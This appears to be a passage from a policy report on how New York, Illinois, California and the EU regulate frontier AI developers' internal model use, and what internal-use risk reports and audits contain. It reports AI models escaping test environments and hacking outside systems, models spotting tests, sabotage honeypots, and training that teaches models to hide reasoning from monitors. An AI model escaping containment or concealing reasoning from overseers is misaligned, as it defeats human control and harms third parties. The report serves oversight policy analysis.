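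Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would change it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained in an accompanying memorandum of broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced an agreement on "certain clarifications". The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) went further than clarification, repealing the RAISE Act's whole article and replacing it with a new one that takes much of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

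The new text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and removes the ban on unreasonable risk. For internal use, a developer's main obligations are to follow its own framework and send summaries to the state. The table compares the two versions with SB 53.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as first passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on internal use | Only what the developer's framework promises | No use that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Only what the developer's framework promises |
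| Regular summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | None | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Control failures that hurt nobody | Reportable only if the model deceived its developer and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | Reportable if they showed a higher risk of critical harm | Same as SB 53 |
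| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

California and New York require frameworks that cover the same topics, but New York's wording is slightly stricter. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic in New York, but only how it "approaches" each one in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two frameworks as identical, but a regulator could use the difference in wording to reject a vague one.

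The differences after filing are more significant. New York's summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may forward a summary to other government bodies, and it must consider sending one to the Attorney General where appropriate. This avoids the problem in California, where the official with the power to sue may not see the document. From 2028, the New York office must also publish an annual report, which can include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law. California's equivalent report is limited to anonymised information about incidents.

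According to BillTrack50, New York's bill also requires large developers to register with the office by filing a disclosure statement, and to pay assessments that cover its administrative costs. The office will therefore have money to employ people who can read the summaries. SB 53 has no comparable registration or fee, so California must work out for itself which companies have passed the computing and revenue thresholds.

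*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) singles out the 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California. The deadline is a smaller improvement than it looks, because the amended act copies California's four categories of incident. Developers will report the same small set of events to New York, only sooner. If a model got out of a test environment but injured nobody, deceived nobody and did less than catastrophic damage, the developer would not have to report it in either state.

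Davis Wright Tremaine calls the department's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad, and the office might use it to require fuller summaries. It probably could not use that authority to give itself the power to stop a model. The legislature stated in the amended act that its intent was "to create more transparency", and it had just repealed the ban that could have supported such an order. New York gave up its rule against dangerous internal use, but it will receive regular information about internal use. Under the first version, the state would have had little way to detect violations.

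### Illinois and the first required audits

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the act as modelled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and undergo audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

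The Illinois law introduces audits, requiring a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audits examine model risks and safeguards, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*). The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and give the full report to the responsible state agency and the Attorney General if they ask for it.

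This partly restores what SB 53 lost in September 2025, and does so two years earlier than California had planned. Its value for overseeing internal use will depend on what the auditors examine. They will learn little about what a company's own agents are doing if they look only at released models and published documents. But if they test whether the company kept its promises about internal use, the state will have an independent account of those controls for the first time.

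### The first year in California

Only California offers any practical experience, since the New York and Illinois laws have yet to take effect. California's Office of Emergency Services has set up a secure website where developers submit their summaries and anyone can report an incident. Its page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, gives no figures for either. The office's first annual report on incidents is due from 1 January 2027, but the act doesn't require the office to publish even the number of summaries it has received. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell whether companies are filing detailed risk assessments or a few general paragraphs.

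The incident rules had a more visible test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself disclosed the event. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reported that the event did not trigger any duty under SB 53, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) also reported that the state considered the hack to be below the act's reporting threshold.

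The act's wording makes this outcome unsurprising. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. Only the deception category remained, and it requires both deception aimed at the developer and a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York's first version would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because the models had acted on their own and defeated the controls meant to contain them. The hack happened less than four months after Hochul signed the amendments that removed that version's definition.

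On 21 August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor these models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. The Next Web reported that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law, which it had supported only after Newsom signed it. As of mid-November, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) still listed SB 53 as the only state law that put safety duties on frontier developers themselves.

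California passed two laws about AI auditors in 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates a category of state-recognised organisations that can verify AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors from 2029. As Moses points out, neither law requires developers to undergo an audit. The laws may make it easier to find a qualified auditor if the Legislature later requires audits.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published that November, treats SB 53 as a first step whose value depends on choices California is still making, such as how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. It describes the approach as letting government bodies verify companies' claims. That description fits the working group's idea but is generous to the act, which, apart from whistleblowers, gives officials almost no way to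 check a summary against anything the company did not write.

Newsom has since moved towards some of the powers that SB 53 lacks. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They include minimum standards set by the state, independent testing during training and development as well as deployment, wider incident reporting, and authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They would also let the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors, which would directly limit one kind of internal use.

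None of this is law yet. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat them as urgent. On the ordinary timetable, a shutdown power passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028.

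## The European Union's rules for models used inside companies

Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can intervene once a danger comes to light. It can require a developer to reduce a model's risks or to withdraw the model from the European market. California's SB 53 contains no such power. The Commission's AI Office supervises the most capable models, but developers do not need its permission to train, use or release one.

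The act grew out of EU product-safety law, however, and most of its duties begin when a product reaches the market. The text does not make clear whether the act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

### How the act could cover an internal model

The act treats models and systems differently. A system is a model combined with other components, such as an interface and tools. Article 2 applies the act to developers that place a system on the EU market or put one into service in the EU. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing them on the market.

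The heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

Suppose a developer connects its newest frontier model to its private code and gives the resulting agent to its engineers in Dublin. Nobody outside the company can use it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, sets out how the act could still apply:

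1. The agent is an AI system. The European Commission takes the same view of AI agents in general, because they usually have some form of interface.
2. The developer puts the system into service when the engineers start using it, since the definition includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
3. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede a European law's articles.)
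4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although the developer has sold nothing.

Recital 97 also contains an exception for a model that a company uses for "purely internal processes", provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) therefore treats the exception as unavailable for these models. The exception might cover a small model that sorts a company's invoices, but it would not cover a frontier model.

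A shorter argument also relies on the act's definition of placing on the market as the first supply of a model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Giving a model to one's own staff might count, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples. Pistillo finds this argument less persuasive than the one based on Recital 97, because it leaves little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

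### The case that internal use falls outside

The main objection comes from the wording of Article 2, which uses "putting into service" for systems but not for models in the same sentence. This suggests that legislators meant to cover models only once they reached the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The opposing argument relies heavily on a recital, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it.

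Under this narrower reading, as Pistillo points out, the act could cover an in-house system built on a weak, specialised model but miss one built on a frontier model. Legislators are unlikely to have wanted this, and the word "always" in Recital 97 suggests that they did not. The broader reading seems stronger for a frontier model that European staff use in their daily work, but no court has confirmed it.

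The argument is much weaker if the developer keeps the agent out of Europe. If only engineers in San Francisco use it, the developer has not supplied it for its own use "in the Union", and the second step of the argument fails. Another clause covers systems outside the EU whose output people use inside it, so the act might apply if the agent's code were sent to Dublin. But that clause refers to systems, and the act's heaviest duties for systems concern high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, which probably would not include a coding agent. A developer could therefore avoid much of the act by restricting an unreleased model to staff outside Europe, at least until it wanted to sell the model there.

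### Research and testing

Two exemptions complicate matters further. One, in Article 2(6), excludes models and systems that a developer builds specifically for scientific research and puts into service only for that purpose. A developer might argue that this exemption covers an agent that designs training experiments.

Pistillo thinks the exemption is narrower. Recital 25 separates scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and keeps other systems within the act even if someone uses them for research. A general-purpose model that also writes commercial software does not have a sole scientific purpose, and a model that improves the training of its successor helps build a product.

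The act defines neither scientific nor product-oriented research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH treats research as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year. It treats scaling up a production process as product-oriented. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not work to make the company's processors train models faster.

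The analogy is useful, though far from decisive. A project can be enormous and still be scientific, as the Large Hadron Collider is. The term "scientific research" in the EU's data-protection law is broad enough to include privately funded technological development. A developer also may not know at the start whether an experiment will lead to a product, since a new learning method could begin as basic research and end up in the company's next model.

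Article 2(8) matters more for accidents. It excludes from the act research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or a system goes into service. If a model escapes during a safety test, its developer can argue that the act did not yet apply. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so an accidental escape fits it poorly.

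It can also be hard to tell when testing ends and use begins. Anthropic gave its staff several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 for "provisional internal use and evaluation" while it was still training the model. Under Pistillo's reading, the provisional use would trigger the act, while the evaluation might not.

The Commission interprets its reach broadly. In September 2026 it told Tech Policy Press that developers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). That period includes internal use, so the Commission does not have to decide exactly when internal use starts. But this was a statement to a news outlet, and it does not explain how the duties fit with the exemption for testing.

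### What the Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the act's broad duties into specific measures. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the act but can show its compliance in another way.

For models that the act covers, the Code's safety and security chapter applies well before release, though the Code does not extend the act to other models. Signatories must assess and reduce systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle". The chapter lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of these risks, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

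Measure 4.2 is the closest the Code comes to a limit on internal use. Signatories may proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Code's glossary defines use to include the signatory's own use, so the measure covers use by a company's staff. Unlike California's review before extensive internal use, this assessment can rule the use out if the signatory finds the risks unacceptable.

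The signatory still makes that decision itself, using risk tiers and acceptance criteria it has defined. Kwon and Casper warn that developers could describe their internal environments as lower-risk and apply weaker safeguards there. A developer might reason that its employees are trustworthy and its network is secure, and so accept a model for internal use that it would never release to the public. That would sometimes be sensible, but less so for an agent that could disable the network's defences.

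Under the Code, giving a model more computing power or access to new tools after its first assessment can trigger another. This suits internal models better than a fixed annual review. However, the developer decides whether a change is material, so a series of small changes might never trigger another assessment.

### What the AI Office learns about an unreleased model

The AI Office should first learn of a powerful model through a notification. Article 52 of the act gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the computing threshold or the developer knows that it will. Developers usually plan large training runs in advance, so the notice could arrive before the model is ready to use. Unlike New York's register of companies, the notice would show the office that a particular model exists.

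The table shows what a signatory owes the AI Office, assuming that the act covers the model.

| Document | When it is due | Does the office receive it if the model is never released? |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that the model will | Yes |
| Safety and security framework | After notification | Yes, but it describes general methods |
| Model Report | When the developer places the model on the market | Only if internal use counts as placing it on the market |
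| Serious-incident report | Within days of learning of the model's involvement | Yes |
| Answer to an information request | By the deadline the Commission sets | Yes, if the office knows what to ask |

The Model Report is the most informative of these documents. It contains detailed test results and describes the model's capabilities and how the developer has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper conclude that the office would not receive a Model Report for a purely internal model. The office would see the company's general policies and hear about serious incidents, but learn little about what the model could do.

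That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the broader reading of Recital 97, which Kwon and Casper also find plausible. If building a model into an internal agent counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due when staff start using the agent. A developer could accept that the act covers the model but argue that the Code's reporting deadline depends on an actual release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, which offers a single report template for the Californian, New York and European regimes, treats the Code as requiring a report on internal use.

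The office might also learn about an unreleased model from the report on a released one. In each Model Report, the developer must describe in general terms how it plans to improve the model over the next six months, including by using other AI models. If OpenAI planned to use an unreleased model to improve a public one, it should mention this in the public model's report. Such a general description would probably not include the unreleased model's test results.

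Incident reporting has a wider scope in the EU than in California. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured and the developer never releases the model. The Code gives signatories five days to make an initial report of such a breach, but reporting still depends on the developer coming forward. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May 2026, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

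### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission (2025). A model first used in 2026 does not get this extra time.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and evaluate models itself. It can also require a developer to reduce risks if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk in the EU. It can require the developer to restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €10 billion in turnover could face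 a fine of up to €300 million.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said at a press briefing on 11 September that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Recall is the act's strongest measure, but it is poorly suited to internal use because a developer cannot recall a model from customers who never had it. If supplying a model to one's own staff counts as making it available on the market, the Commission might be able to restrict that supply. But the restriction would apply to the European market, and the developer's staff in California could presumably keep using the model.

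The power to require risk reduction is more promising. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until its developer had fixed the safety problems. This would work on a model that had never been released, and would address the way recent models escaped. Pandit also pointed out that acting against one model at a time has a weakness, because the developer can say it has shut that model down and moved on to another.

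Experts disagree about whether any of these powers cover models still in testing. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there was no clear consensus, because the act is product legislation. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, is more confident that the Commission has the powers it needs, but he described the power to restrict or recall as applying to dangerous models "placed on the EU market".

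The AI Office also needs staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They must cover released models as well as any internal ones that come to their attention.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to Soares, the Office asked how developers protect their models, allow outside testing and monitor models after release. One security question, about whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of, was directly relevant to internal use (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

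In October the office asked for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems over the summer. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presented the cases as a test of whether the act covers such escapes. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

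These requests show that the Commission is willing to investigate what happens inside companies, though so far it has only asked questions. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged it to go further by evaluating models and, if necessary, imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also asked the EU to verify developers' claims about computing use and test results. Verification would be especially valuable for internal models, because which models the office hears about depends on the computing figure.

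*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against the two companies could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission responded that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. More than four months had passed since OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. That is slow for dealing with an internal model that might be dangerous now, although the Commission was using new powers on a disputed legal question.

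People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned this theory in October because the incidents happened during testing. If the Commission opens proceedings, it will have to explain why the testing exemption does not protect the companies, and the companies could challenge that explanation in the EU's courts.

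## What an internal-use risk report contains and who can check it

The Californian, New York and European rules let companies decide most of what a report contains. For that reason, Delaney and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a guide in April 2026 to what a report should include. The guide recommends more than the law requires, and many of its recommendations follow what Anthropic and other leading developers have already published. It therefore describes what a conscientious company might file, and the summaries that California receives could be much less detailed.

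### The argument a company has to make

Delaney and colleagues want each report to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to use. The company has to show only that using the model internally adds little to the risk from AI systems that are already public. Much of the evidence therefore compares the internal model with public ones, for example on how much help each could give an employee with a pathogen. One drawback is that the standard loosens over time, since the same internal model looks safer as public models become more dangerous.

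The company makes its argument twice, once for a model that misbehaves on its own initiative and once for an employee or contractor who misuses or steals it. Each time it considers means, motive and opportunity. For a coding agent that can edit training code, the report would cover:

- **Means:** whether the agent could sabotage the code without anyone noticing. The company would report the share of real engineering tasks in its own codebase that the agent can complete, how well it recognises when it is in a test, and how much of its reasoning people can read.
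- **Motive:** whether it would try. The evidence includes "honeypot" experiments, which give the agent an apparently unwatched chance to act against the company, and any odd behaviour during ordinary work, even if it did no harm.
- **Opportunity:** whether it could succeed. The company would describe what the agent can access, how much of its code goes into use without human review, and what fraction of known bad actions the monitoring system catches.

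An employee's means to cause harm depend on how much the model would help with a weapon or a cyberattack. Evidence of motive comes from background checks and records of security violations. Evidence of opportunity includes the number of people who can copy the model's weights or use a version without safety filters.

Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from means to fail first, because models keep improving. Arguments from opportunity depend on how thoroughly the company last tried to defeat its own controls. In the long run, they expect companies to rely mostly on motive, even though it is the hardest of the three to measure. A model may behave well in a honeypot because it has recognised that it is being tested. A company can also damage its own evidence. At least twice, Anthropic unintentionally trained models, including Mythos Preview, against their chains of thought, the written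 reasoning that a model produces before it acts. Such training can teach a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read.

Companies should also include the strongest arguments against their own conclusions and give a reason for any evidence they leave out. Otherwise a regulator can't tell whether a missing test was irrelevant or went badly. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, it said some sabotage tests were unnecessary because the model had limited abilities as an agent.

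### When a new report is due

Under the guide, a model needs a report if it poses more risk than anything the developer has released. It might be more capable, have fewer safeguards, or have gone through a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. If the model undermines the previous safety case, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update. Otherwise it files every quarter, and if little has changed it can largely repeat its last report. A new system prompt or a single extra tool would not trigger an update, but the quarterly report should cover small changes that add up to a large one.

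A 14-day deadline counted from when staff got Mythos Preview would have fallen on 10 March, three weeks before the end of the calendar quarter. Staff could still have used the model for two weeks before the regulator heard about it.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies file a report after every significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They also want companies to report each new privileged use, such as letting a model generate training data for the first time, even if the existing safety case covers the risk. They acknowledge that frequent triggers could encourage companies to rush their reports or file them improperly. Both schemes also depend on the company noticing that something important has changed and admitting it.

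### What to publish and what to keep confidential

Delaney and colleagues would put everything about insider threats in a separate confidential annex. Details of who gets access, what the monitoring looks for and how the company vets its staff would help a regulator, but they would also help a spy working at the company. They consider the material on AI misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary, though they suggest companies bear in mind that a misbehaving AI system might read it too.

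Some sensitive information is already public. Anthropic acknowledged in its February 2026 risk report that its security did not yet cover threats from sophisticated insiders. This is important for a government to know, and it would be hard to learn from a company that reported only its strengths.

Charnock and colleagues organise disclosures by subject instead of by threat. The table gives examples from their four categories, with the main benefit and danger of disclosing each.

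| Category | What the company would disclose | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Benchmark scores, differences from its public models, and the share of computing that goes to running internal models | Outsiders can follow progress that they would otherwise miss | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up in response |
| Usage | The tasks models do, how long they run without human steering, and how much of their work experts review | Outsiders can estimate how serious an accident might be | Competitors learn research methods, and the company may attract criticism |
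| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, results of stress tests, and scores on tests for misalignment | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers or a misaligned model may learn how to get around the safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, and what the company will do if a model behaves badly | Outsiders can judge whether the company manages its models responsibly | The company may avoid examining itself closely, or use a competitor's weak rules to excuse its own |

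For most of these dangers, they recommend publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted auditors. This protects trade secrets and security better than it protects the company from embarrassment, since a regulator may still dislike what it reads even if journalists never see it. That is a disadvantage for the company, but it is also much of the reason for having a regulator read the report.

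They also pick out four disclosures that offer a lot of benefit for little burden:

1. which behaviours the company monitors and how it plans to respond to them
2. how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
3. which safeguards are in place
4. what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how

A company could answer the first three questions with a few reassuring paragraphs. The last requires a number, and the company should have supporting records that someone else could inspect.

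Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic for confidential summaries, because a false statement is risky only if someone eventually obtains evidence that contradicts it. California's office cannot demand that evidence.

### Disclosing how AI builds AI

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 26 October 2026) describes a framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) that would have companies tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models. The description below draws on *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026), a detailed plan with the same aim that the group set out in August.

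ARI borrowed the structure from the reports that listed companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. A developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The plan would cover companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

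The filings would rely on figures that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing that goes to autonomous AI work. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. Companies would also report what share of the AI's output people examine, and whether their review meets a set test of meaningful oversight. Part of the test is whether reviewers have time to assess what they approve. An engineer who approved 2,000 changes in an eight-hour day would have about 14 seconds for each, so the company could fail the test even if it truthfully reported that a human had reviewed every change.

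The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The public would get summaries of the material on safety, evaluation and oversight, as well as an annual government report combining information from all the companies.

If a filing looked worrying, the government could examine the company itself or send in an accredited private examiner with access to internal records. The findings could lead to stricter reporting duties, count towards a decision that the company had broken its own safety framework, and inform the next federal standards. Separately, the plan would let senior officials halt development or internal use for 72 hours on evidence of severe and imminent harm, and for longer if they went to court.

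ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This should make honesty safer, but a company that reported an imminent danger might still receive an emergency order, so its lawyers would have some incentive to describe the danger mildly.

ARI also hopes the filings will help settle whether automating AI research leads to runaway progress or to a loop that stalls. Most of the evidence is now held by companies that have commercial reasons to keep it private.

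### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic voluntarily published some figures of this kind on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. When Claude leads, a person sets a broad goal and checks the result, and Claude does most of the work in between. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

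About 30,000 agents were running on the company's internal platform at any time. Monitors checked each action before it happened, and in August they blocked roughly 20,000 of more than a billion actions, or about 0.002 percent. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged about 100,000 conversations a week. After automated filtering and an initial review, the 50 or so most serious went to human reviewers.

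These numbers are unusually specific but hard to interpret. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. To find out which, a company has to plant bad actions and count how many the monitors catch, as Delaney and colleagues recommend. Anthropic acknowledged that the line between AI-led and AI-assisted work is subjective, and that comparing companies would require common methods and outside verification. It plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

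Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had already gone through an outside review. The company published a redacted version and gave METR a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared how the two versions described how much AI had sped up research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

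The wording matters because METR disagreed with Anthropic about a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this, even if every sentence was accurate. A state official who read a confidential summary with similar wording would be in much the same position.

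### What it takes to check

METR also investigated the pace of research for itself. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

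METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Its main benchmark estimate was 1.9 times, which fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. If specialists with this much access can't narrow the range further, a regulator is unlikely to do so from a summary of a few pages.

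Readers can't check METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that it had relied on redacted evidence. The public therefore has an independent opinion, which is worth much more than the company's own, but has to trust METR's judgement of the evidence.

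METR also depends on companies inviting it back. In its assessment of four companies earlier in the year, it avoided encouraging comparisons between them and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. METR stands by its findings. These compromises seem reasonable for a voluntary exercise, but a regulator with a legal right of access would have less need to make them.

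Reviews as deep as METR's are still unusual. In December 2025, Gomez, Buick and colleagues reported in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that outside checks mostly covered particular model abilities and standard security certifications. They saw little evidence that anyone outside was checking whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, and wrote that such checks largely left out the risks of internal use before release. METR's work in 2026 has begun to change that, and the audits that companies promised in a White House accord could go further.

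Gomez and colleagues also point out that an audit of a model goes out of date quickly and may not be feasible for an unreleased model that changes rapidly. Access controls, logs and monitoring systems change more slowly. A regulator with a small staff might therefore learn more by examining the controls around internal models than by trying to test every new version. But it would need technical access to the company's systems, and granting that access creates a security risk.

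### Whether outside tests come before internal use

An external safety test can't protect against the dangers of internal use if it happens after staff have started using the model. In a survey published in November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, asked OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind whether external safety tests took place before or after broad internal use. Only three companies gave an answer on timing. One finished its external tests before and another afterwards. By the time broad internal use began, the third had finished its tests for scheming, hacking ability and situational awareness (whether a model understands its own circumstances, such as being in a test), but not necessarily the rest.

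The companies' internal requirements varied just as much. One had no formal risk management requirements for internal use, while another applied the same effort to internal use as to release. OpenAI referred to its Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, or OpenAI expects it to, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, whether or not the model is ever released. OpenAI said it had no such model at the time.

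The survey also listed safeguards for broad internal use. Companies reported limiting access to helpful-only models and keeping logs for at least 30 days, but none selected analysing all internal interactions for abnormal activity. These answers are self-reported and now a year old. Anthropic's monitoring of every agent action in August 2026 suggests that at least one company has since changed its practice.

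### A mock summary for a coding model

Suppose a company called Example Labs sends California a summary about Coder, an unreleased model that its engineers use every day. The table's middle column shows what the state could verify with its current powers, and the last column shows what an auditor could do with access to the company's systems.

| Statement in the summary | What the state can do now | What an auditor could do |
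|---|---|---|
| "Since 2 March, 2,000 engineers have used Coder, including on training code for its successor." | Take it on trust | Check access logs |
| "Coder completes 70 percent of a set of past tasks from our codebase. Our best public model completes 50 percent." | Take it on trust, though it could test the public model on other tasks | Run the tests again |
| "Experiments that Coder designed used 30 percent of our research computing." | Take it on trust | Check computing records, if they are complete |
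| "An expert reviews 40 percent of Coder's changes to training code." | Take it on trust | Inspect a sample of changes and time the reviews |
| "Our monitor caught 92 of 100 planted acts of sabotage." | Take it on trust | Plant new ones |
| "We found no sign that Coder has harmful goals." | Take it on trust | Review the tests, but not settle the question |
| "Our published framework requires us to stop using Coder if the monitor catches fewer than 90 in 100." | Verify it by reading the framework | Check whether staff have ever ignored the rule |
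| "We conclude that catastrophic risk is low." | Take it on trust, or disagree with the reasoning | Give a second opinion |

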